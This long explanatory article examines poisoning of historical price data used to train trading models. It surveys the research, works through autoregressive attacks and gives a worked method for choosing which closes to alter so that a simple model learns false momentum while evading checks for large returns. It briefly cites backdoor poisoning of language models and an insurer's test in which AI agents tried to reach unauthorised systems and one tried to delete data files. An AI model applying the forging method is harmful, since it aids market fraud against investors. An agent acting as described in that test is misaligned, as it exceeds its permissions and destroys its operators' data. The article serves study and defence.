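# Poisoning the historical price data used to train financial prediction models

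## How price history trains a trading model, and what it means to poison it

Many investment firms trade on forecasts from statistical models. These models learn from price history, the record of an asset's prices and trading volumes over months or decades. Poisoning that history means altering it so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The idea comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deceive or corrupt learning systems. Research in that field has dealt mostly with images and text. Price data goes through more preparation than photographs do before training, and that preparation changes the effect a false figure can have.

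### From raw record to trade

Calder Freight is an invented haulage company. The five numbers recorded for its shares each trading day are the opening price, the highest and lowest prices, the closing price and the volume, meaning how many shares changed hands. One Tuesday in March, Calder opened at $49.60, ranged between $49.30 and $52.10, and closed at $50.00 on a volume of 800,000. Traders call this set of numbers a bar, or a candlestick, after the way it is drawn on charts. A bar can also cover a single minute, so the number of bars grows quickly. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Kronos*, trained a general forecasting model on more than 12 billion bars from 45 exchanges.

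Raw prices contain jumps that don't change anyone's wealth. If Calder splits each share in two in June, the price halves overnight while every holder owns twice as many shares. Data vendors, the firms that collect, clean and sell market data, remove the jump by multiplying all earlier prices by an adjustment factor. J-Quants' *How to calculate adjusted prices*, a guide to Japanese exchange data, uses a factor of 0.5 for a two-for-one split and does not adjust for dividends. The vendor QUODD does adjust for dividends. Its factor is the previous day's close minus the dividend, divided by that close, so a $0.60 dividend after a $30.00 close gives 0.98. Applying both factors changes Calder's March close from $50.00 to $24.50. CRSP, the Center for Research in Security Prices, also adjusts volumes for splits. Because their methods differ, two vendors can hold different figures for the same day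 without either being wrong.

Next, the model's builders usually convert prices to returns, the proportional change from one period to the next. Calder closed at $49.50 on the Monday, so Tuesday's return was 1.0 percent, and it stays 1.0 percent after adjustment because the factor rescales both days' prices equally. Returns make a $5 share comparable with a $2,000 one. *KiT* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which forecasts American and Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, achieves this by turning each bar into logarithms of ratios. Other builders use dollar differences between successive days, as *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) did with Google's share price. If an adjustment factor is wrong, the error distorts only the return across the date of the split or dividend, but it rescales every earlier dollar difference.

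The builder must then turn the series into a set of worked examples. Gallagher and colleagues cut theirs into windows, each a run of 30 consecutive days of past values, and trained a small neural network to choose between "buy" and "sell" for a 14-day horizon. For Calder, one window would hold the 30 closes up to that Tuesday. Its label, the answer the model should learn to give, would be "buy" if the close 14 trading days later was higher than Tuesday's and "sell" if it was not. The builder then slides the window forward a day and repeats, which yields roughly 2,500 examples from ten years of daily prices. A few lines of code compute the labels from later prices, so nobody assigns them by hand. Models that forecast a price path use the later values themselves as the answer.

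Fitting a model means adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until its answers match the correct ones as closely as possible on average. This process picks up any pattern in the price history that improves the match, whether real or planted. Real patterns are faint. Zhang and Li measured how well their model ranked assets by future return, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and its average of 0.057 was the best of all the models they compared. A planted pattern might not need to be strong to compete with real ones, though this is an inference, not a measurement. Patterns learned in one market can also hold in others. Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, trained a neural network on pictures of price charts and found that what it learned from American shares predicted foreign ones equally well.

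Before risking money, builders run a backtest, which simulates how the strategy would have performed on past data. Gallagher and colleagues trained on data from 2006 to 2014 and evaluated with simulated trades on the years to 2018. Zhang and Li trained on data up to the end of 2023, used 2024 and 2025 for tuning, and tested forecasts on the first hundred days of 2026. Their backtest traded Chinese shares from May 2025 to April 2026, charged 0.125 percent on each purchase and 0.225 percent on each sale, and returned about 65 percent a year. Most of that period overlaps with the tuning data, so the return probably overstates how well the model would do on new data.

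*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) points out that a model can have instabilities that backtests on past data never reveal. Poisoning adds another problem, because the backtest also uses price history. If a forger has planted the same false pattern in the years held back for testing, a model that has learned the pattern will score well for it.

In live use, the model receives the latest window and returns a forecast. *The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways forecasts become trades. Either the model recommends buying, selling or holding and a person decides, or a connected program places the order itself. Because markets change, firms also retrain the model as new bars arrive, often dropping the oldest, so today's live price becomes part of next month's training data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng,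 Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists continuous retraining among the conditions that distinguish finance from other fields.

### One false price, four stories

NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. A model or a trader can also get a misleading price in several other ways, and writers on finance sometimes don't distinguish between them. Calder's Tuesday close, which should be $50.00, can become $52.00 in four ways.

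In one example of data poisoning, someone with access to a stored copy of a price history changes a day's closing price two years later, along with the closing prices on other days chosen for the attack. The false close falls between that day's true high and low, so the day's prices still look possible. A fund then trains a model on that copy. The model's forecasts are off for as long as the fund uses the model, even though every price it receives after training is genuine.

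An attacker could instead leave the history intact and target a model that the fund finished training last year. On the Tuesday itself, the attacker arranges for the model to receive a close of $52.00, either by tampering with the data feed or by buying heavily in the last minutes of trading. This changes the model's forecast but not its parameters, and the direct effect ends once Tuesday drops out of the 30-day window. Deployment-time attacks like this one, also called evasion, have been studied much more than poisoning. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), altering a share's price by 0.02 percent pushed trading models to the attacker's chosen forecast more than 89 percent of the time, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Hofweber and colleagues propose another deployment-time attack, in which small, real price movements lead many firms' models to predict a crash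 and so to cause one.

Even specialists mix up these first two cases. Zeng and colleagues list a 2016 attack by Scott Alfeld and two co-authors under data poisoning, although they describe the attacker as altering the inputs to a "fixed and known" forecasting model. Alfeld classes it as a deployment-time attack in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019), which contrasts it with the training-time attack developed in that paper. The label matters because success at one kind of attack is weak evidence that the other would work. An evasion attack has to fool a finished model at one moment, whereas a poisoned price must still have an effect after cleaning, adjustment, averaging with thousands of honest examples and a backtest before it can change a trade.

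In the third story someone spreads a false rumour of a takeover, investors believe it and buy, and Calder really does close at $52.00. This is ordinary market manipulation, which works by deceiving people. Hofweber and colleagues give other traditional forms, including coordinated selling and spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to complete them. All of these can be profitable even if no trading model exists. The $52.00 is still an accurate record of a distorted market, and it will enter the training data of later models. If the manipulator traded in order to shape those models, the same conduct is also poisoning, and that case needs separate treatment.

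Price data can also be wrong without an attacker, as when a clerk mistypes a closing price or a vendor misses a dividend. *Adjusted closing prices* (2011) found that Yahoo Finance had omitted a dividend of $0.2794 per share that a bond fund paid in December 2007, which made the site's adjusted prices wrong. Legitimate improvements to a database can change historical values too. Dartmouth's *Changes in CRSP Data* records that many historical returns on a widely used research site shifted slightly after CRSP merged in daily New York Stock Exchange data for 1925 to 1962. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish an accidental error from a deliberate one, and identical errors do the same harm. But an attacker can choose which days to alter and by how much. Accidental errors therefore show that a respected record can contain wrong values, but not that someone could use such values to steer a model.

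### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a model forecast badly across the board. NIST classifies this as an availability attack and notes that such attacks usually show up in ordinary performance measures. A fund would not use a new model that loses money in the backtest, so the attacker gains little unless the backtest is also compromised.

A subtler attack leaves the model broadly accurate but makes it err in a direction that suits someone. *AI Product Security* (2023) gives the example of an attacker who poisons a financial forecasting model to shift the predicted price of one stock and so aid a securities fraud. Alfeld and colleagues imagine an owner negotiating the sale of a company. The buyer will forecast profits from past quarterly figures, so the owner reschedules sales and large purchases to make later quarters look like a recovery. The owner doesn't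 forge any figures, and the rescheduling may even be legal.

The third aim is a backdoor, a learned response that stays hidden until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In the first well-known case, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the image classifier then gave the false label to any picture with the patch. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to forecasting. It inserts a trigger into the training series, immediately followed by a target pattern, the false forecast the attacker wants. For Calder, the attacker might insert five days of small, specific ups and downs followed by a sharp rise, and repeat this sequence at many points in the record. The attacker must later reproduce those five days in the live data. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control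 of both the training data and the live data, which is hard when the live data are market prices.

### The parts of a threat model

A claim that such an attack works means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can alter and wants. The attacker may know everything about the data and the model (white-box, in NIST's terms), almost nothing (black-box), or something in between. Alfeld and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the original series, how it was prepared and the learning method. Trading firms keep such details secret, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that the firms' models probably learn from public data, so an outsider can train a substitute model and practise the attack on it.

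What an attacker can change depends on which copy of the data they can reach, and at what stage. Gallagher and colleagues tested evasion and poisoning on the same kind of network, and poisoned it by swapping finished "buy" and "sell" labels. That attack requires access to the firm's prepared training set. Someone who can only alter a vendor's raw prices, or only trade in the market, can influence the training data in different and more limited ways.

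The attack budget limits how many values the attacker may change and by how much. Lin and colleagues set the number of points in time to poison, the series affected and the largest change allowed, while Gallagher and colleagues limited themselves to changing a tenth of the labels. These limits don't measure how difficult or expensive the changes would be to make. Someone with access to the data can easily overwrite a stored closing price, but moving the real closing price by the same amount might require a lot of money.

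NIST classifies attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. Attacks on financial models need to be classified by payoff as well. Unless the attacker only wants sabotage, they must hold a position that gains when the model errs and have some idea of when it will err.

### Why prices are not like pictures

Windows of prices overlap, unlike the pictures in a typical collection of labelled photographs, where altering one example leaves the rest alone. With 30-day windows that advance a day at a time, Calder's Tuesday close is an input in 30 successive examples, so altering it changes all 30. When Lin and colleagues planted triggers, this overlap meant that a window might contain only part of a trigger or of the target pattern, leaving no sharp line between poisoned and clean examples. They treated the backdoor as active only when the window contained the whole trigger.

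A photograph's label usually comes from outside the picture, and researchers distinguish attackers who can change labels from "clean-label" attackers who cannot. Price labels, however, generally come from the same series as the inputs. Alfeld and colleagues show this with a model that predicts each quarter's profit from the previous two quarters' profits. The third quarter's profit is the label in one training example and an input in the next two, so changing it alters all three examples.

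Suppose Calder's shares closed at $51.00 fourteen trading days before the Tuesday. The window ending on that earlier day is labeled "sell" if the Tuesday close is recorded correctly as $50.00, but "buy" if it is recorded as $52.00. Here too, the false close changes the label even though every price in the window is genuine and nobody has edited the label file.

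## Who has warned of the risk, and how little has been tested

Industry bodies and international regulators list data poisoning among the dangers of using AI in finance. Most of their warnings are about training data in general, and they rarely mention prices. Experiments that test poisoning on price-forecasting models are rarer than the warnings.

### Warnings from industry and regulators

The closest warning to one about price history comes from the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a non-profit through which banks and technology firms develop shared software. In the data poisoning entry of its AI governance framework for financial institutions, FINOS warns that fraudsters could feed misleading information over time to a trading model that keeps learning from new data without adequate checks. The entry also lists market data among the outside feeds that an attacker might compromise.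 A vendor's false closing price for Calder Freight would be one example. But FINOS does not mention stored price history, and none of the five works it links to tests an attack on prices. One of them is the experiment with patched training pictures that made backdoors well known.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it observed that large data providers had been buying smaller competitors, that predictive models in financial markets often depend on these providers' data, and that models trained on similar data tend to make similar predictions. It also named data poisoning as a type of cyber attack on AI models in general. Together, these points imply that a false price at one popular vendor could mislead many firms' models at once and in the same direction,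 but the FSB did not draw that conclusion. Its concern about concentrated providers was mainly that an outage or a cyber attack would disrupt the firms that rely on them, and its concern about data quality centred on the huge collections of text used to train language models. On poisoning, it cited definitions from the US Treasury, NIST and others, but no experiment on prices.

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, goes a little further. It describes attackers who gradually undermine a model's performance by putting biased or incorrect data into its training set. That description fits an attacker who only wants the model to forecast badly. It fits less well with a skewed forecast for one share or a backdoor, either of which a dishonest trader could profit from. A fund watching for a slow decline in accuracy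 could miss both.

The FSB published the final text on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the revisions covered AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The seventh of its twelve voluntary practices is for firms to keep training and testing data accurate, reliable, complete and secure. In one case study, a large life insurer tested an attack on its AI agents, not on training data. It found that the agents could be manipulated and could try to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

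IOSCO, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, represents the regulators of share and derivatives markets, so a warning about price data would fall within its field. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) explains data poisoning in a footnote, with the example of an attacker who introduces malware into the training data. That example does not cover a false closing price, which is an ordinary number that a scan for malicious code would miss. A more useful footnote quotes a US Treasury report that lists testing datasets, as well as training datasets, among the things attackers could target. For a trading model, that covers a backtest run on falsified prices. IOSCO leaves a full discussion of cybersecurity to specialist bodies.

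These documents show that officials take the general idea seriously, but they are weaker evidence about price data than their number suggests, because they draw on one another. IOSCO takes its account of attacks on AI from the Treasury, and the FSB's 2024 report cites the Treasury and NIST.

### Counting the tests

In their survey, Zeng and colleagues sort published attacks on financial AI by the stage at which they occur. Under data poisoning they discuss eight papers: those by Gallagher and colleagues, Scott Alfeld and two co-authors (2016), Kure and colleagues (2025), Villani and colleagues (2024), Salem and colleagues (2022), Kutbi (2025), Zhan and colleagues (2024), and Chen and colleagues (2025). The survey includes attacks that could be applied to finance, whether or not anyone had tried them there. The table, which follows the survey's descriptions, shows that few of them had been.

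| Study | What the attacker alters | Data in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and colleagues | "Buy" and "sell" labels | Share prices and futures returns |
| Alfeld and co-authors (2016) | Inputs to a fixed forecasting model | Synthetic series and natural gas prices |
| Kure and colleagues | Labels, chosen at random, and images | Photographs and insurance claims |
| Villani and colleagues | Examples that a program sorts into groups | Pictures and text |
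| Salem and colleagues | Disguised pictures that teach a hidden second task | Pictures |
| Kutbi | Small patches on training pictures | Faces |
| Zhan and colleagues | A few examples in each round of retraining | Synthetic points on a plane |
| Chen and colleagues | Invented user activity | Records of cloud services |

None of the eight papers reports the most direct experiment, which would be to alter historical prices, train a forecasting model on them and measure how its forecasts change. Three of the papers use financial data, and two of those concern price forecasts. One is the 2016 paper, which should not count because Alfeld and colleagues class it as a deployment-time attack. In the other, Gallagher and colleagues swapped labels but did not change the prices.

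For most of the other papers, the case for a danger to finance rests on analogy. Zeng and colleagues write that Kutbi's work on patched faces applies directly to the face recognition that some payment systems use, which is plausible, since both involve pictures of faces. Zhan and colleagues' experiment is further removed from finance. It used artificial points on a plane, and the attacker added a few malicious examples each time the model updated. The error rate was only 0.73 percent after ten rounds but had reached 30 percent by the fifteenth. A firm that retrains its trading model every month would want to know whether false prices can build up like that, but Zeng and colleagues apply the experiment to credit and fraud models, not to trading.

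Kure and colleagues used real financial records. After they swapped 5 percent of the labels on insurance claims, the share of frauds that their model caught fell from 88 percent to 47 percent. This is good evidence that a small amount of poisoned data can badly weaken a financial model, but insurance claims differ from prices. Each claim is a separate record, and its label can be wrong while the rest of the record is right. A trading model's labels usually come from later prices, so an attacker who can alter only the price history cannot swap labels at will.

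The survey's list of eight papers also omits two relevant attacks. One, by Alfeld and colleagues, targets autoregressive models, which forecast the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the most recent ones. The forger alters the historical series before the victim learns from it, although the experiments used synthetic data, not market prices. The other is Lin and colleagues' backdoor for forecasting models. The survey's total is therefore a poor guide to how much research exists, since it leaves out these two papers and overstates the evidence by including the 2016 one.

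Researchers have more often attacked trading models after training than poisoned the data used to train them. *Taking Over the Stock Market* tested five shares in each of three price ranges and found that tiny alterations to the data fooled the models at a high rate in all three. In one week of the tests, however, alterations prepared on data from a normal market were less effective at making a model predict a rise. For *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), researchers altered a few words in tweets and fed them to three models that forecast share prices partly from social media. An investor who followed the fooled models would have lost an additional 23 to 32 percent. Neither study retrained a model on the altered data.

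The contrast with language models is even sharper, because researchers have tested poisoning itself on them, and at scale. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included planted documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This result contradicts the natural assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make bigger models harder to poison.

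The figure of 250 can't be carried over to prices. Ten years of daily closes for Calder yield roughly 2,500 training examples, so 250 poisoned ones would be a tenth of the total, a far larger share than in any of the language experiments. A trigger phrase can also be a string of characters that appears nowhere else in the training text, whereas five days of small price movements will probably resemble many unaltered weeks, and the model will have learned from what happened after those. The method does carry over, which was to vary the number of poisoned examples and the size of the model separately so that Souly and colleagues could tell which of the two mattered.

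### Why there are so few

Secrecy explains the lack of tests on the models that trading firms use. Firms do not publish their models, and licences restrict the sharing of much market data. Zeng and colleagues list proprietary datasets and deployment settings among the obstacles to reproducing research in this field. But secrecy doesn't explain the lack of tests on stand-in models, since daily share prices are easy to obtain and Gallagher and colleagues used public data and a small neural network. Computing power can't be the obstacle either, because a model that learns from a few thousand closing prices takes very little to train compared with a language model with 13 billion parameters.

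Market noise better explains why a victim might never notice an attack than why so few people have tested one. Suppose a fund's strategy gains 0.05 percent on an average day, daily results typically land about 1 percentage point above or below that, and poisoning halves the average gain. The fund would need about 6,400 trading days of results, or 25 years, to be reasonably sure that the drop was not bad luck, at the usual threshold of two standard errors. A researcher can detect the effect more easily by training one model on unaltered prices and another on poisoned ones, then running both over the same days. Much of the market noise cancels out in the comparison because it affects both models.

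Firms also have reasons to keep quiet. A fund that found forged prices in its training data would have to admit to clients that it had traded on them, and one that tested the attack on its own models would reveal details of its methods by publishing the results. If firms are staying silent for these reasons, evidence exists that outsiders can't see, and regulators are poorly placed to uncover it. The FSB (2025) found that authorities' monitoring of AI in finance was still at an early stage, with gaps in their data. When IOSCO surveyed regulators and self-regulatory organisations, about half did not answer a number of questions about data, models and wider risks. IOSCO has since issued a toolkit to help supervisors prepare for AI. The silence is still weak evidence either way, because firms that had never looked for forged prices would also have nothing to report.

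Academic habit probably matters more than any of these. Alfeld and colleagues remarked in 2019 that researchers on adversarial learning had paid little attention to autoregressive models, even though these models are common in finance and many people there have a motive to attack them. The notable exceptions they named were two earlier papers, both with Alfeld as lead author. Most researchers in the field work with pictures and text, where standard datasets exist and anyone can see when a stop sign has been mislabeled as a speed limit sign. A forecast of next month's price can't be checked until the month is over.

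The threat may also have received little study because it is minor. Zeng and colleagues rate attacks that alter labels or input values as more demanding than those that add new examples, because the attacker needs access to data further upstream. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* points out that all traders on an exchange, honest or not, receive the same market data and can disturb it directly. A manipulator can therefore influence a trained model by placing orders, which is easier than breaking into a vendor's database and waiting months for someone to retrain the model.

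That is a reasonable argument about which attack a criminal would choose first, but a weaker reason to ignore poisoning. The two attacks can overlap, because a distorted price stays in the record for the next round of retraining. The harm depends on how many historical prices an attacker must change, and by how much, to shift a trading model's forecasts. The eight papers in Zeng and colleagues' survey contain no estimate of either.

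## How an altered price changes a fitted model

An autoregressive model is a short list of weights for a series' most recent values, so a reader can work out by hand how a false value affects it. An attacker can exploit the existing weights or corrupt the historical data used to estimate them.

### Steering a model whose weights are fixed

Despite its title, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) describes attacks on a model that has already been fitted. In its small example, which covers one week, a forecaster named Bob predicts each day's value as 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value from the day before that. Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, so Wednesday's forecast is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. Bob then treats that forecast as a real value, so Thursday's forecast is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1.0, and Friday's is 0.5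 × (−1.0) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74.

Suppose Alice, the attacker, gets Bob to believe that Tuesday's value was 2.1. His forecasts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday become 0.45, −1.035 and −0.7875. The edit raises Wednesday's forecast but lowers the other two, because Tuesday's value has a negative weight in Thursday's forecast and the change carries forward to Friday's.

Alice can't choose all three forecasts freely. If she wants 1, 10 and 10, she can get the first two, but Bob's weights then make Friday's forecast 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4. She has to settle for the closest forecasts she can get while keeping her edits within a limit, giving more importance to the days she cares about. Bob's forecasts change in direct proportion to her edits, so standard optimisation software can find the best edits. She may not need inside knowledge of the model. If she sees Bob's three forecasts and knows that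 Tuesday's value was 2 and that he uses two weights, she can find the weights by solving two equations.

In the same paper, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford took American natural gas prices from 2014, subtracted the average and fitted a model with five weights, which they used to forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike to 0.15 above the average on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Both could only raise past prices, and by no more than 0.1 in total, measured in price units rather than as a percentage. Spread evenly over five past days, that would raise a price of $4 by half a percent each day.

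The first attacker came very close to both spikes. The second achieved the later dip but largely missed the earlier one, which was unreachable given the budget and the ban on lowering prices. Bob's −0.6 shows how raising past prices can lower a forecast. The results appear as a graph for one contract on one date, so they show that the method can work on real prices, but not how often it would. When the researchers varied the budget and tried 1,000 targets, the best edits had less of an advantage over random ones at smaller budgets.

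Alice also sees all the recent values before she alters any of them, which few real attackers could do. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) removes this advantage. Its attacker nudges the process itself, one step at a time, without knowing future values, and must account for how each nudge affects later values. In one version, the attacker starts without knowing either the process or the forecaster's model and estimates both from observation. But the forecaster's weights stay fixed in this paper too.

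### Changing the weights themselves

The training-time attack by Alfeld and colleagues begins earlier, when Bob has a series of past values but no weights. He first turns the series into overlapping examples, each a row in a table. A series of *n* values and a model with *d* weights give *n* − *d* rows, so six values and two weights give four. Any value away from the ends of the series appears in *d* + 1 rows, once as the answer and *d* times as an input. Bob then fits the model by least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between his predictions and the answers.

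Earlier attacks on this kind of fitting altered only the inputs or only the answers. Neither method works here, because each value is used as both an input and an answer, and Alice can't change it in one role without changing it in the other.

She has a set of target weights that she would like Bob to learn, and her problem has two levels:

- **Inner problem (Bob's):** find the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors on the edited series.
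- **Outer problem (Alice's):** choose edits, within the budget, that minimise half the squared distance between Bob's resulting weights and the target weights.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. To solve the outer problem, Alice has to work out how Bob will respond to each possible set of edits. Most research on optimal poisoning uses the same structure. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) apply it to models that predict a number in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. They note that poisoning these models has received less attention, even though industries from drug development to hedge funds use them. Their attacker adds false examples to increase the model's overall error. Alice instead alters existing values to produce a particular wrong model, a goal closer to that of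 a dishonest trader.

Alice finds her edits using projected gradient descent. She starts with small random edits and fits the model as Bob would. She then calculates how a slight change to each value in the series would affect her distance from the target. This calculation multiplies two parts, one for how the series becomes rows and one for how the rows determine the weights. She moves every edit a small step in the direction that reduces the distance. If the edits now exceed the budget, she replaces them with the nearest permitted set, which is the "projected" step. Then she refits the model and repeats until further steps make almost no difference. If Bob prepares his data differently, she replaces only the first part of the calculation.

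### How far the weights moved

Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on 100 artificial series of 100 values each, generated by random models with seven weights. An altered value in the middle of a series therefore changed eight of Bob's 93 rows. The budget limited the overall size of the edits, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, to 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2. The smallest budget allows a typical change of 0.025 to each value, while the random noise in the series had a standard deviation of 1. Alice's target weights lay at one of three distances from the weights Bob would have learned from the honest series.

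The paper reports that even the smallest budget shifted Bob's model by 0.911 on average when the target was 1.294 away, but this figure is wrong. It comes from subtracting the average loss, 0.393, from the distance, 1.294, which gives 0.901, not 0.911. More seriously, the paper defines the loss as half a squared distance, so it must be converted to a distance before subtracting. A loss of 0.393 corresponds to a distance of √(2 × 0.393), or about 0.887. By the paper's own definition, Bob's weights ended up about 0.41 closer to the target, less than half the published shift.

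The table below shows the distances for the smallest and largest budgets, converted in the same way. The conversion is approximate because the square root of an average is not quite the average of the square roots, but the paper's medians give nearly the same distances.

| Distance to target before the attack | Loss with no edits | Mean loss, budget 0.25 | Distance left | Mean loss, budget 2 | Distance left |
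|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.294 | 0.837 | 0.393 | 0.89 | 0.294 | 0.77 |
| 1.399 | 0.979 | 0.573 | 1.07 | 0.446 | 0.94 |
| 1.514 | 1.146 | 0.722 | 1.20 | 0.580 | 1.08 |

The second column is calculated from the definition because Alfeld and colleagues did not report a result for a budget of zero. The omission matters because, for the nearest targets, the first 0.25 of budget appears to cut the loss from 0.837 to 0.393, while raising the budget eightfold, to 2, only cuts it further to 0.294. Small edits should have roughly proportional effects, so the first 0.25 should not reduce the loss more than three times as much as the next 1.75.

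In a simpler model, with one weight fitted to 100 independent values with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible edits with a budget of 0.25 would move the weight by only about 0.035. Seven-weight models of strongly patterned series can be more sensitive, but a shift of 0.41 is more than ten times as large. The attack may be that powerful on such series, or the printed losses may be on a different scale from the one the paper defines. A run with no edits would have shown which explanation is correct.

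The researchers were puzzled that the loss rose much faster than the distance as the targets moved further away. This happens partly because the loss is calculated from the square of the distance. From the nearest targets to the furthest, the distance grows by 17 percent, which would raise the loss by 37 percent even without an attack, but the reported loss rises by 84 percent.

None of this undermines the method, which correctly accounts for a value's double role, and the losses do fall with every increase in the budget. But the experiment is poor evidence of how large an edit an attacker would need. It also measures success by the distance between two sets of weights, which does not show how much Bob's forecasts would change, and it omits the usual step of converting prices to returns.

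### What one false price does to returns

Calder Freight closed at $49.50 on Monday and $50.00 on Tuesday. Suppose it closed at $50.00 again on Wednesday. The true returns for Tuesday and Wednesday are 1.0 percent and zero. If a forger changes Tuesday's close to $52.00, the recorded returns become 5.1 percent and −3.8 percent. The false price therefore adds a sharp rise followed by a sharp fall to the model's training data.

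The algebra is simpler with logarithms of prices, whose differences nearly equal percentage returns when the changes are small. Raising one day's log price by *e* raises that day's return by *e* and lowers the next day's by *e*. All other returns stay the same, and so does the total return over the period.

The simplest model of returns multiplies today's return by a single weight to forecast tomorrow's. A positive weight means that rises tend to follow rises, which traders call momentum, and a negative weight means that prices tend to reverse. If we ignore the average daily return, which is close to zero, the least-squares weight is the sum of the products of each return with the next one, divided by the sum of the squared returns.

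Call the true returns on four successive days A, B, C and D, and let the forger raise the closing price on the second day by *e*. B becomes B + *e* and C becomes C − *e*. Three products change, and multiplying them out shows that the top of the fraction changes by

*e* × (A − B + C − D) − *e*²

The bottom changes by 2*e* × (B − C) + 2*e*². If the forger chooses days without looking at the returns around them, the terms in brackets are as likely to be positive as negative and cancel out on average. The −*e*² in the change to the top is negative whether the forger raises or lowers the price, so on average careless edits push the weight towards a false sign of reversal.

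A false adjustment factor works differently, because it changes only one return. Montañés and Ruiz (2026), in *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios*, give the general formula for a single altered value. If the false factor changes that return by *f*, the numerator changes by *f* times the sum of the returns on either side, and the denominator changes by *f*² plus 2*f* times the true return. A large error inflates the denominator and shrinks the weight towards zero. Neither change includes a term that always pushes the weight towards reversal.

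### A year of daily returns

Suppose Calder has 250 daily returns with a standard deviation of 1 percent and no true pattern, so the correct weight is zero. With returns measured in percent, the bottom of the fraction is about 250. Chance alone gives the fitted weight a standard error of 1/√250, or 0.063, so unaltered records would produce weights between roughly −0.12 and +0.12 in 19 years out of 20.

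Suppose a forger alters five closing prices by 2 percent each, at least three days apart so that the edits don't interact. Each edit subtracts 4 from the numerator and adds 8 to the denominator, so the weight becomes −20/290, or about −0.07. That is close to one standard error, so nobody could distinguish it from luck. This weight is an average over many possible choices of days. In any one year, the terms that cancel in the average would move the result by about 0.03 either way.

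A more careful forger makes smaller edits and chooses which days to edit. The forger computes A − B + C − D around every day in the record, picks the 25 days on which the sum is furthest from zero, and raises the price by 0.5 percent where the sum is positive or lowers it by 0.5 percent where the sum is negative. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the sum has a standard deviation of 2 percent, and its average size on the chosen tenth of days is about 4.1 percent. Each edit therefore adds about 0.5 × 4.1 − 0.25, or 1.8, to the top of the fraction. Together the 25 edits add about 45 to the top and reduce the bottom from 250 to about 211, which gives a weight of 0.21.

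That figure treats the edits as separate, but the best days are often next to each other, and allowing for this lowers the weight to about 0.18. Both figures are estimated from averages, not simulated, but each is about three standard errors from zero. Reversing the direction of every edit gives a weight of about −0.2. If the forger had made the same 25 edits on random days, the weight would have been only −0.02.

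The forger chooses days when A − B + C − D is large, which happens when the price zigzags, for instance with returns of 1, −1, 1 and −1 percent. Raising the second day's price by 0.5 percent turns these into 1, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. This smooths out part of a natural reversal, and after enough such edits the record shows momentum that the market never had. The altered returns are mostly smaller than the true ones, so Calder looks slightly less volatile than before. A check that searches only for unusually large returns is therefore unlikely to flag these edits, whereas five 2 percent edits would be easier to detect and have less effect.

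Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, found something similar in models of physical systems fitted by least squares to a single recorded run. An attack has more effect when it reduces the variation in the inputs, which corresponds to the shrinking denominator in Calder's fraction. Russo also found that keeping the edits small does not by itself make them hard to detect. An altered value disturbs the model's errors at two successive steps, and the link between those errors can reveal the attack.

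Choosing which days to edit requires knowing the returns on the two days after each edit. Someone rewriting an old record can calculate these from prices that are already public, but someone trying to produce the same effect by trading would have to guess them.

In a longer record of ten years, with 2,500 returns, five edits of 2 percent would move the weight by less than 0.01. The careful forger would need about 250 edits to keep the weight near 0.2, although a weight of that size would then be around nine or ten standard errors from zero. The effect on this simple model depends on the share of the data altered, unlike the effect on the language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

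Trading costs determine whether a weight of 0.2 would change any trades. In Zhang and Li's backtest, buying and selling a share cost a total of 0.35 percent. With a weight of 0.2, the model would forecast a gain above that cost only after a rise of more than 1.75 percent, which happens on about ten days a year at Calder's volatility. A weight of −0.07 would require a fall of 5 percent, which would almost never happen.

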